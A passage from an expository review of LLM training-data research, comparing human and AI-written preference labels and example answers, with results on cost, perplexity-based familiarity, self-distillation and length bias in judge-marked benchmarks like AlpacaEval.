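UltraFeedback outscores HH-RLHF, the best human set, by 2.9 points, and instruction following accounts for more than 40% of that lead. This category combines two versions of AlpacaEval with IFEval, which uses a program to check whether an answer meets requirements such as a minimum word count. Without this category, UltraFeedback still leads by about two points, so AlpacaEval's judge can't be the only reason for the lead.

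On the exact-answer tests, though, HH-RLHF is a weak baseline, since training on it lowered the starting model's scores. The best human labels did about as well on these tests as the best synthetic ones. Training on the 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena brought the average score to 50.5, and training on UltraFeedback, with three times as many pairs, brought it to 50.7.

The synthetic advantage in this experiment came from UltraFeedback and, to a lesser degree, Nectar. Capybara, Orca and AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 labels, which are also synthetic, all finished below both of the human-annotated datasets, HH-RLHF and HelpSteer.

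Chatbot Arena's low averages come mostly from low safety scores. Training on its 2023 votes put the model only 0.3 points behind UltraFeedback's overall-score version on instruction following, but lowered its safety score by more than 24 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic replies. If safety had stayed at the starting model's level, the 2023 votes would have averaged 58.8, the best of any human dataset. The six-category average therefore depends partly on whether the labellers' preferences match what the benchmarks reward.

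AlpacaFarm, which released both human and GPT-4 labels, is the closest to a matched comparison in the table. The GPT-4 version scored 0.7 points higher and had twice as many preference pairs. Neither version changed the starting model's average by more than 0.6 points, so this is a weak test of either kind of label.

Size does not explain UltraFeedback's lead over HH-RLHF. When HH-RLHF was cut to the same 60,908 pairs, UltraFeedback still led by 3.2 points under DPO and 4.3 under PPO. Size may matter more in the comparison with HelpSteer. Ivison and colleagues also trained on parts of UltraFeedback, and the five parts with about 10,000 pairs each had average scores between 57.3 and 58.6, similar to the 58.0 from HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labelled pairs. Each part was also narrower than the full dataset, because it drew on either one source of prompts or one band of models. It is therefore unclear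 whether the full dataset does better because it is larger or because it is broader, and the study had no set of 60,000 HelpSteer-style pairs for comparison.

Three of those parts differed in the strength of the models that wrote the answers. The average score was 57.3 with answers from the strongest models, 58.1 with the middle group's and 57.5 with the weakest models'. Ivison and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's choice of the better answer mattered more than the quality of the answers. How that choice was obtained also mattered somewhat, since averaging the aspect scores did 0.7 points better than using the overall score. Human annotators can score aspects separately too, as HelpSteer's did, and their 9,270 pairs did about as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530.

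Another of their results bears on the suspicion that models score higher when trained on the judge's own preferences. Longer PPO training kept raising the AlpacaEval 2 score, while scores on IFEval and school mathematics eventually fell. Weakening the KL penalty also raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the mathematics score. This is probably because the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 was also the AlpacaEval 2 judge, so optimising harder for the reward also raised the benchmark score.

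### The same pairs with human and AI labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came much closer to isolating the effect of who labels the data in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of answers that humans had already labelled. The model first explained which answer was better, then gave a probability for each. Because the order of the answers affected its choice, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. When two summaries were swapped, the large model still favoured the same position for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model did so for 56%.

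They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a small PaLM 2 model by reinforcement learning, and had people judge the results.

| Human evaluation | SFT | RLHF | RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against SFT | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against SFT | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and correcting for length lowered their win rates against SFT to a similar level, 61% for RLHF and 59% for RLAIF. AI labels were clearly better only for harmlessness. The tasks were narrow and the models were small and from one company, but the results are strong evidence that replacing human labels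 with AI labels isn't enough to produce a large lead.

The tie is a little odd because the reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting held-out human choices. For helpful dialogue, they predicted 67.8% correctly, compared with 76.0% for those trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues note that the human training labels and the test labels came from the same source. The human-trained reward models may have learned some of those annotators' habits, which would do little to improve an assistant for anyone else.

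In a side-by-side reading of the summaries, the RLHF model sometimes invented details where the RLAIF model did not. The RLAIF model was sometimes less fluent, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" although the original post had not raised that question. A win rate can miss this kind of sameness across answers. These observations are only impressions, however, and a small blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference in quality.

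### Labels compared with better example answers

Even if AI labels are as good as human ones, labelling may not be the best use of a strong model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that in the popular recipe of the time, GPT-3.5 wrote the example answers for SFT and the stronger GPT-4 then labelled the preferences. The improvement from the preference stage might therefore have come from using a better model.

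The researchers tested this on several base models with the same prompts from ShareGPT. In the usual recipe, they trained each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO with GPT-4's labels on the rest. This second step often raised AlpacaEval win rates by more than ten points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. But training on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, with no preference stage, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 wrote the example answers as well as the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The researchers found the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

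This is surprising because the same model, with the same prompt, supplied the training preferences and judged the benchmark, which favoured the labels. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the problem is the quality of the answers being compared. A label can only pick the better of two answers, and if both are well below what GPT-4 would write, a model learns more from imitating GPT-4's answers than from choosing between the two. In their simulation of 100 possible actions ranked by quality, imitating a teacher whose choices centred on the 80th percentile gave better results than preference training that started from a student centred on the 40th.

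This result is in some tension with the UltraFeedback experiment, in which stronger models' answers made little difference. The different starting points may explain this. Ivison and colleagues began with a model that had already had thorough SFT, whereas the usual recipe in the Sharma experiment began with a short round of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers. In either case, a gain after training on GPT-4's labels does not by itself show that those labels are better than human ones.

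Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their result to human feedback. A hurried annotator may write something worse than the answer they would choose from a pair, so human preferences can add information that human example answers lack. For a model, writing an answer can take less compute than comparing two, because comparing means processing much more text. The experiment also evaluates models only on AlpacaEval and contains no human labels.

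### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues gave human and synthetic preference data equal budgets. They estimated that a human record cost $1.30, based on a project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 records. A synthetic record cost 1.94 cents for summarisation and 1.02 cents for helpfulness. Nearly all of the synthetic cost was for labelling, because the labelling model, Qwen3-32B, produced 32 votes for each pair.

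All three parts of their synthetic data came from models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model played a user with a randomly chosen persona, wrote the assistant's replies and generated two candidates for the final reply. Despite the personas, it kept repeating a few stock phrases. The researchers discarded conversations with overused five-word sequences. This and other filters removed about half of the raw output. The human data on helpfulness came from HelpSteer3 and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and the human data on summaries of Reddit posts came from OpenAI's TL;DR dataset.

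They trained three base models, Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to compare the trained models' answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts for each task.

Most of the improvement in helpfulness from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. For $400, a developer gets about 39,000 synthetic pairs or 307 human ones, and models trained on so few human pairs stayed close to their untrained level. Beyond that, more synthetic data brought little benefit, and at $1,000 Olmo's win rate had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that extra examples from one small generator and one labeller contained less and less that was new. If so, the narrowness of the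 synthetic data did lower benchmark scores, but only after tens of thousands of examples.

Results with HelpSteer3 kept improving with more data. At 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, the human data beat the best synthetic result at any budget for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. For Llama and Qwen, it must therefore also have beaten a synthetic set of about the same size, which cost only $100. So on helpfulness, human data was better per example for at least two of the three models, while synthetic data was far better per dollar at low budgets.

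On summarisation, by contrast, synthetic data beat human data at equal numbers of pairs as well as at equal cost. Even with $13,000 of human data, none of the three models matched its peak win rate with synthetic data. Llama's best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Small amounts of human data harmed Qwen, which could already summarise to some extent before training. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human examples, recovered at about 6,000 and reached 53% at 12,000. Synthetic data achieved a higher win rate for a few hundred dollars, which buys roughly as many pairs.

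This result does not show that the model judged summaries better than people did. Training began with SFT on the preferred summaries, so the result depended on the quality of the summaries as well as the labels, and the summaries in TL;DR date from 2020. The benchmark also favoured the synthetic labels, because its judge's instructions shared much of their wording with the instructions for labelling the synthetic pairs. Both sets of instructions called for coverage, accuracy and coherence and played down the poster's tone, which the human labellers may have valued.

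A preference for longer replies may have helped synthetic example answers in 2023, but it is a less likely explanation here, because on helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data averaged 82 tokens per reply, compared with 288 for those trained on HelpSteer3.

To check the judge, two of the researchers each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66% of the time. The judge therefore agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. However, with 50 comparisons, each figure could easily be off by ten points. The 60% agreement between the researchers also suggests that many of the summaries were hard to tell apart.

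SHP was by far the weakest human source. It pairs Reddit comments and treats one as preferred if it scored higher despite being posted later. After training on SHP, each of the three models scored lower on helpfulness at some budgets than it had before training, and stricter filtering didn't fix this. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the poor results to people voting for humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and to forum comments not reading like an assistant's replies. A later version of SHP also did poorly in the 14-dataset comparison, raising the average by only 0.1 points. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from SHP after correcting for length, with either human or AI labels. Since new labels didn't help, the comments themselves are probably part of the problem.

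### Combining the two, and current practice

Pooling human and synthetic labels, the simplest way to combine them, has produced disappointing results so far. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summarization on both kinds of label. The resulting assistant beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, but the difference was not significant.

Banerjee and colleagues divided a $13,000 budget between human and synthetic preference data and found that the mixture nearly always did worse than the better source alone. Llama's win rate on summaries was between 52% and 56% with every mixture, compared with 59% with human data alone. Synthetic data is so much cheaper that spending 90% of the budget on human helpfulness data still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for every human one, and the numbers come close to equal only when human data gets 99%. The researchers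 tested splits that gave human data 95% to 99% of the budget, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a small, carefully chosen set of human labels.

Pooling human and synthetic preference data can improve a reward model without improving the assistant trained with it. Ivison and colleagues added several human and synthetic datasets to UltraFeedback and trained a 13B reward model on the mixture. Its score on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, rose from 61.0 to 79.8. The assistant trained with it averaged 61.6, slightly below the 62.2 from UltraFeedback alone. Cui and colleagues also found that adding human data raised their reward model's average accuracy at predicting human choices from 66.8% to 71.0%, but nearly all of the gain was on tests related to the added datasets. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons kept out of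 training, accuracy went from 65.1% to 65.2%.

None of these experiments involved choosing which pairs to send to people. A developer could use AI labels for the easy pairs and pay for human judgement only where the model is likely to be wrong, or use a small human sample to estimate and correct the model's bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent theoretical work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, which gives guarantees for recovering human preferences. This may not also produce better assistants, because reward-model accuracy carried over only weakly to assistant quality in the experiments above.

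Developers use AI feedback both to replace human labels and to supplement them. Lambert describes how using a model to judge answers has spread from labelling pairs to running benchmarks. More recently, developers have used it for rubric-based rewards, where a judge scores an answer against written criteria during reinforcement learning on tasks that have no verifiable answer. The published experiments can't fully explain why the leading companies still value human preferences, since they use models much smaller than those companies' products. The HelpSteer3 result offers one possible reason. A company that can afford far more than $13,000 may care less about the cheapest early gains than about which data keeps improving its model.

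## Controlled tests of whether models learn better from model-written answers

Researchers can test whether a model learns better from model-written answers by keeping the questions fixed, changing only who writes the answers, and grading the trained model against known solutions. Du and colleagues came close to this design with 50 competition problems, but did not establish why the model's solutions worked so much better than people's. The most developed explanation is familiarity, the idea that a model learns more from answers worded much like its own.

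### How researchers measure familiarity

Most researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which depends on the probability that a particular model gives to each token of an answer:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × sum of log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens) )

N is the number of tokens. Suppose each word is one token and, after reading the career prompt, a model gives the words "Find a mentor" probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. "Shadow a beekeeper", with probabilities of 1/32, 1/2 and 1/64, has a perplexity of 16. The beekeeper answer may still be better advice, since perplexity measures only how predictable the words are to that model.

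Perplexity is the exponential of the SFT loss per token, so an answer with low perplexity starts training with a low loss. If a model would have written almost the same answer anyway, training on it changes little. The familiarity explanation is therefore incomplete, because a familiar answer must also contain something worth learning.

Human answers tend to be less familiar to models than model-written ones, sometimes by a wide margin. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that experts' summaries of court opinions had median perplexities of 34 to 77, depending on the size of the model being trained, compared with 10 to 19 for summaries by Qwen3-14B. The study stresses that this is only a correlation.

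### Human and model answers to the same questions

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) used five datasets whose human-written answers included the reasoning or code as well as the result. These were GSM8K (the GSM of earlier sections), the algebra part of MATH, which contains competition problems, the programming datasets HumanEval and MBPP, and ECQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about common sense. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same questions. The researchers then trained the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on each set of answers, using 1,000 questions for mathematics and common sense and fewer for programming.

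| Test | Learner | Untrained | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3% | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 35.0% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| Algebra | Mistral | 18.5% | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Algebra | Llama 2 | 12.5% | 12.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4% | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| ECQA | Llama 2 | 59.7% | 63.1% | 65.6% | 67.8% |
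| HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
| HumanEval | Llama 2 | – | 14.6% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |
| MBPP | Llama 2 | – | 20.0% | 20.2% | 20.4% |

Training on GPT-4's answers produced higher scores than training on human answers in every comparison, although for Llama 2 the difference was often small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, training on a thousand correct human solutions raised Mistral's score by only 2 points, while training on GPT-4's solutions raised it by 18.

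A program marked all of these tests by checking final answers or running code. No judge was involved, so judges' possible preference for familiar text can't explain the gains. The training questions can't explain them either, because they were the same whoever wrote the answers. This rules out two of the five candidate explanations, at least for short reasoning problems.

Training on human answers also damaged other skills more. Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4% after training on human algebra solutions, but rose to 55.3% after training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems. That was not far below its score after training on GSM8K's own training questions. Llama 2 was an exception, scoring slightly higher on GSM8K after training on the human algebra solutions than after training on GPT-4's. Both learners were already chat models, so human text may have shifted them away from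 patterns learned in earlier training. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) supports this explanation with results from five models, in which higher-perplexity training data went with larger losses on other tasks.

### Four controls

GPT-4 and Claude might be better at mathematics than the learners, or they might explain more. Ren and colleagues ran four further experiments to separate the effect of familiarity from these advantages.

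The researchers first tested the effect of detail. GPT-4's algebra answers averaged 327 tokens, about twice the length of the human solutions. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for fuller step-by-step answers, the average rose to 452 tokens and Mistral's accuracy dropped from 30.2% to 23.9%. They also had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step while keeping their style. These averaged 484 tokens and gave 22.3% accuracy. The three sets of answers ranked in the same order on GSM8K. More detail is not always better, though these results are weaker evidence about whether the original human solutions were too terse.

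Next, the researchers changed the wording of the answers while trying to keep the content the same. GPT-4 and Claude each paraphrased their own answers, and the researchers sorted the versions into sets with lower and higher perplexity.

| Answers by | Learner | GSM8K, lower / higher perplexity | Algebra, lower / higher | ECQA, lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mistral | 60.0% / 54.7% | 30.3% / 23.1% | 72.2% / 70.2% |
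| GPT-4 | Llama 2 | 42.4% / 38.0% | 15.3% / 13.1% | 65.5% / 65.4% |
| Claude | Mistral | 58.6% / 49.4% | 27.7% / 21.8% | 71.4% / 70.0% |
| Claude | Llama 2 | 43.3% / 32.6% | 13.7% / 12.1% | 67.8% / 61.9% |

Training on the more familiar version gave better results in all twelve comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. But the less familiar paraphrases may also be less clear or contain new mistakes, so familiarity may not be the only difference. Wording also doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between GPT-4's solutions and human ones. On GSM8K, training on GPT-4's less familiar paraphrases still scored 11 points higher than training on the human solutions, so either something besides wording helped or the human solutions were even less familiar.

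To avoid relying on a stronger model, the researchers had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style, with two of its own correct answers as examples. Training on the rewrites gave 51.0% on GSM8K, against 43.4% for the originals, and 69.0% on ECQA, against 68.0%. On algebra, Mistral often introduced errors while rewriting, so only the 24% of rewrites that still reached the right answer were used for training. These gave 19.6%, against 20.6% for the full set of human solutions. A fairer comparison is with the human solutions to the same 240 problems, which gave 17.4%, but the difference is only about 17 of the 752 test problems. The filter also removed a quarter of the GSM8K rewrites, and the remaining problems may have been easier to learn from.

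In the last experiment, GPT-4 corrected the learner's own answers, keeping whatever was right and changing as little as possible of the rest. The corrected answers were shorter than GPT-4's own (134 tokens against 165) and presumably less expert, yet Mistral averaged 46.8% over the five tests with either. It also scored 46.9% after training on corrected answers that Llama 2 had drafted, even though these were less familiar to it (perplexity 3.5, against 2.5 for its own corrected answers). Llama 2 got its best average, 33.2%, from its own corrected answers, against 31.8% from GPT-4's. So a learner doesn't need a stronger model's full solutions, but beyond a certain point, making the answers more familiar didn't help Mistral further.

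### Wrong solutions that beat correct human ones

Filters that keep only correct answers complicate many of these comparisons. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal et al., 2025) instead trained models on solutions that all had wrong final answers, written by Google's Gemma 2 27B. The trained models, including the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, were base models with no chat training, so preserving chat habits could not explain any advantage.

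With 594 training examples of each kind, Gemma 2 2B scored 29% on GSM8K with human solutions, 38% with correct model solutions and 40% with wrong model solutions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39%, 58% and 59%. Wrong model solutions also beat human ones on MATH and MBPP, by smaller margins, and correct model solutions did best. Qwen2.5 1.5B improved on programming but gained little in mathematics, where it already scored well before training. All these figures are the best scores during training, which inflates the results for every dataset.

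A solution with a wrong final answer can still be mostly sound. When Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's solutions with wrong answers, six had only minor faults, while four of ten with correct answers were fundamentally flawed. They then mixed in solutions that they had asked the model to get thoroughly wrong, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Gemma 2 2B's score on MATH fell from 23% with none of these solutions to 18% when they made up a quarter of the data, 14% at half and 8% when they were all of it. Its loss at the start of training was nearly the same for all these sets (0.55 to 0.59) and much higher for the human solutions (0.86). The human solutions still gave a score of 17%, higher than any set that was at least half nonsense, so low initial loss didn't make up for bad reasoning.

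Paraphrasing helped here too. After Gemma 2 27B reworded the human MATH solutions, with instructions to add nothing, the 2B model's score rose from 17% to 20% and the 9B model's from 30% to 37%. The 9B model did better with these than with Gemma's own correct solutions, which gave 34%. Rewording lowered the perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems too little to explain the 9B model's seven-point gain. The paraphrases probably helped in some way that perplexity doesn't capture, perhaps through clearer layout or more regular steps.

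Imitating only the surface of a model's style isn't enough. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, the volunteers' second version had headings such as "But wait..." to mark where an attempt had gone wrong, and the score fell from 5.5% to 5.0%. Having a model insert self-checks into an ordinary chat model's solutions didn't help either.

### Where low perplexity misleads

Perplexity predicts training results fairly well across very different datasets. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models to compare ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each, on ten base models. Datasets with lower perplexity tended to raise benchmark scores more, and perplexity was a better predictor than answer length or how closely the training topics matched the test. The synthetic answers in Alpaca helped on most tests, while the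 academic tasks in FLAN lowered most scores. These results are correlational, because the datasets differed in their questions and in other ways as well as in their answers. Each dataset's effect also varied a good deal from model to model.

When the questions stay the same and every answer comes from a model, perplexity is a less reliable guide to which answers make better training data. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, revised the earlier account after finding cases where selecting by perplexity led to the wrong data. On GSM8K, Claude's direct answers had a lower perplexity for Mistral than step-by-step answers (1.96 against 2.09) but gave a lower score (59.2% against 62.7%). Step-by-step answers did better here, which also weakens the 2024 finding about them. A repetitive or heavily structured style can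 have low perplexity because each word is predictable from those before it, even if the learner would rarely begin an answer that way.

Their remedy, self-aligned perplexity, shows the learner one of its own answers to another question before measuring the perplexity of a candidate answer. Candidates that depart from the learner's own style then get a higher perplexity. Choosing data this way gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, about 0.7 points better than the best single method of generating answers. The choice of answers made little difference on GSM8K but a large one on a test of using software tools, where Qwen2.5 scored between 33.9% and 45.7%.

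In the most detailed challenge, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five base models on each set of solutions. Qwen2.5 7B did best with solutions that were neither the most predictable to it nor the least. Solutions from Qwen3 8B had a perplexity of about 1.9, and training on them gave a score of 52.0% on four mathematics tests. Slightly more predictable solutions from Magistral-Small, at about 1.7, gave 47.6%, and much less predictable ones from GPT-OSS-20B, at about 3.9, gave 42.7%.

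Yang and colleagues propose that good training text contains tokens the learner would not normally pick but would still rank high among its candidates. For example, a token with a probability of 10% is fairly surprising but may be the learner's second choice. They divide the sum of the tokens' ranks by the sum of their surprisals (each the negative log of the token's probability) and look for a low ratio. Across the generators, this ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the trained models' scores, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They also used each measure to choose one of 33 solutions to every problem. Qwen2.5 7B scored 53.2% when trained on the solutions with the lowest ratio, 46.4% with the least surprising solutions, and 45.7% with randomly chosen ones. The tests cover only mathematics, apart from a check on GPQA, a set of science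 questions, and the researchers do not yet have a theory of why the ratio works.

The most capable generator did not reliably produce the best data either. Data from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 trained Qwen2.5 7B less well than data from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) reports the same pattern for nine generators in mathematics. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the generator that scored highest on a test of using information in the prompt produced the learner that scored lowest. Because these comparisons include no human answers, they are weaker evidence against the advantage of model-written answers over human ones than against the simple rule that lower perplexity means better data.

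### Training a model on its own answers

In theory, training a model on an exact, unfiltered sample of its own output should not change the model on average, because the updates from different answers cancel out. Familiarity alone therefore should not make training data useful. Any improvement has to come from changing the sample, such as by filtering the answers or generating them with different settings.

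*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) trains a model on its own programs without checking whether they work. Only the settings change when the model writes them, with its randomness adjusted and some unlikely tokens excluded. This training raised the share of problems that Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, from 42.4% to 55.3%, with most of the gain on harder problems. Models from the Llama and GPT-OSS families also improved. A model can therefore improve substantially on an exact-answer test without training on a stronger model's answers or getting new information about which answers are right.

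*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on unfiltered model output can lower performance, and that gains depended on having the model check its own answers strictly before training. Even a correctness filter can let bad reasoning through. When Ren and colleagues trained Mistral on its own correct answers to the multiple-choice questions in ECQA, it scored 58.6%, compared with 68.0% when trained on human explanations. Many of Mistral's answers had reached the right option without sound reasoning. On algebra, where a lucky guess is less likely, Mistral scored 25.7% after training on its own correct answers and 20.6% after training on human ones. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a model's own reasoning made better training data than reasoning from the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

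A more elaborate form of self-distillation gives a copy of the model extra information, such as a correct solution or an error message, and trains the model to match the copy's token probabilities. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two such methods in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* Earlier tests of one of them, SDPO, had used the same programming problems for training and evaluation. When the researchers trained on only some of the problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on those problems but lowered it by 2.5 points on new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded programs that passed the tests, raised the score on new problems by 3.7 points. For Olmo 3 7B, SDPO lowered the score on new problems by 9.9 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 2.6.

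After SDPO, the larger Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct programs in eight attempts at each training problem, which Adhinarta and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. A benchmark that reused the training problems would have shown a large improvement even though the model's solutions became more alike and it got worse at new problems. The result doesn't carry over directly to plain training on a model's own answers, because SDPO's training signal comes from a copy of the model that has seen extra information.

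### More uniform questions about a television

Prompts can also be familiar or unfamiliar to a model. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) built a system to answer customers' questions from the manual of a Samsung television. For one training set, professional annotators wrote 534 questions and Llama 3 8B answered them. The two synthetic sets had 416 questions about the same sections of the manual. Llama 3 8B wrote both the questions and the answers in one set, and GPT-4o wrote both in the other. Since a model wrote the answers in every set, the comparison is between human and synthetic prompts.

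The synthetic questions were more alike than the human ones. They averaged 0.63 to 0.64 on a measure of similarity between every pair of questions, against 0.55 for the human ones, and 26 to 27% of their word pairs were distinct, against 35%. Their perplexity for Llama 3 was also lower, about 13 against 15. Yet Llama 3 gave better answers after training on them. Three linguistics students judged 100 answers from each version of the model and rated 82 as good after training on Llama's synthetic data, 78 after GPT-4o's, and 69 or 70 after training on the human questions, depending on whether a person or GPT-4o had corrected the answers. The model had 75 good answers before this training.

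With 100 answers each, most of these differences could be due to chance. An automatic measure of how many claims the manual supports gave the same ranking, but GPT-4o-mini computed it, so this test isn't protected from judge bias as the mathematics tests are. The synthetic questions were also longer and came with different answers, so uniformity may not have contributed to the gain. The result conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that real users' prompts beat synthetic ones for general chat.

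Lewis and colleagues tested familiarity more directly by mixing the two synthetic sets. For each section of the manual, they compared the perplexity of Llama's examples with that of GPT-4o's. They put the examples that were more familiar relative to their counterparts in one blend and the rest in another, with half of each blend coming from each model. On the 534 human questions, which the trained models had not seen, the manual supported 91.0% of claims by models trained on the familiar blend and 88.3% by those trained on the unfamiliar one, a modest but statistically significant difference.

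### The same prompts for more than fifty generators

For general chat, Feuer and Hegde's WildChat-50M collection shows how much benchmark scores depend on which model writes the training answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six models, using user prompts from the same source. GPT-4o-mini judged MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length. Programs scored the other three tests in the table, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

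| Generator | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (out of 10) | IFEval | BBH | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0% | 6.86 | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 25.1% | 6.05 | 26% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 6.23 | 34% | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1% | 6.26 | 38% | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3% | 6.03 | 29% | 49% | 30% |
| Command R+ | 13.4% | 6.05 | 28% | 49% | 32% |

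Changing the generator tripled the AlpacaEval win rate but moved scores on reasoning and knowledge by only a few points. It also affected scores on IFEval, which needs no judge, so GPT-4o-mini's judging can't explain all of the difference between generators. The learner's familiarity with the generator's writing explains little of the difference in AlpacaEval win rates, since Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version of the learner, came fourth, well behind a model from another company. However, in a separate, smaller experiment, Feuer and Hegde found better results when the generator and learner came from the same family.

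The trained models closely matched their generators' style. In 80 MT-Bench answers, Qwen2.5 72B used bold type 741 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 808 times. Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times, and the model trained on its answers used it 331 times. Accuracy transferred less well. In a few cases, Llama 3.3 70B beat the Qwen-trained model but the Llama-trained model did not, and in most of these the judge cited factual errors by the Llama-trained model. Training on a generator's chat answers seems to transfer its thoroughness, clarity and tone more readily than its knowledge.

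A model trained on a mix of answers from several generators had benchmark scores close to the average for models trained on each generator separately, so mixing brought no benefit. The mixture may not have been very varied, however, because Feuer and Hegde also found that different models' answers to the same prompt were unusually similar.

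## Audits of benchmarks marked by language models

In Feuer and Hegde's experiment, changing the generator tripled a model's AlpacaEval win rate but moved its scores on knowledge and reasoning by only a few points. One possible reason is that a model learns habits from its training data that the judge rates highly. Suppose a generator answers the career prompt with a bold heading, five bullet points and a cheerful close. SFT on that answer makes the trained model (the student) more likely to produce each of its tokens, so the student learns the layout along with the advice. A judge from the generator's family then compares the student's answer with a plainer one. If the judge tends to pick the layout it would have used, the student's win rate rises even when a user would find both answers equally useful. This can happen without the student having access to the judge or the test questions.

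This loop would favour synthetic answers over human ones, because most people don't write like the judge. It could even make uniformity an advantage, because a student that has seen only one layout will use it every time and avoid the layouts the judge marks down, which a student trained on hundreds of writers will sometimes use.

### Length

In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference answers and judges the comparisons. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, had the same model answer the test prompts again with different instructions about length. It won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked to be concise but include all the necessary information, and 64.3% when asked to give as much detail as possible.

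To correct for length, they fitted a regression to verdicts that the judge had already given:

P(model m beats baseline b on prompt x) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ )

Here θ is a model's general strength, and σ is the S-shaped curve from the Bradley–Terry model. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the strength of the length effect for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows for prompts that are harder for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero after fitting the formula, then averaging over the 805 prompts, gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers had been equally long.

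With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. GPT-4's June 2023 version, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the rankings as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places. Open models that had gone through preference training generally lost the most. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with 38 models the increase was not quite statistically significant.

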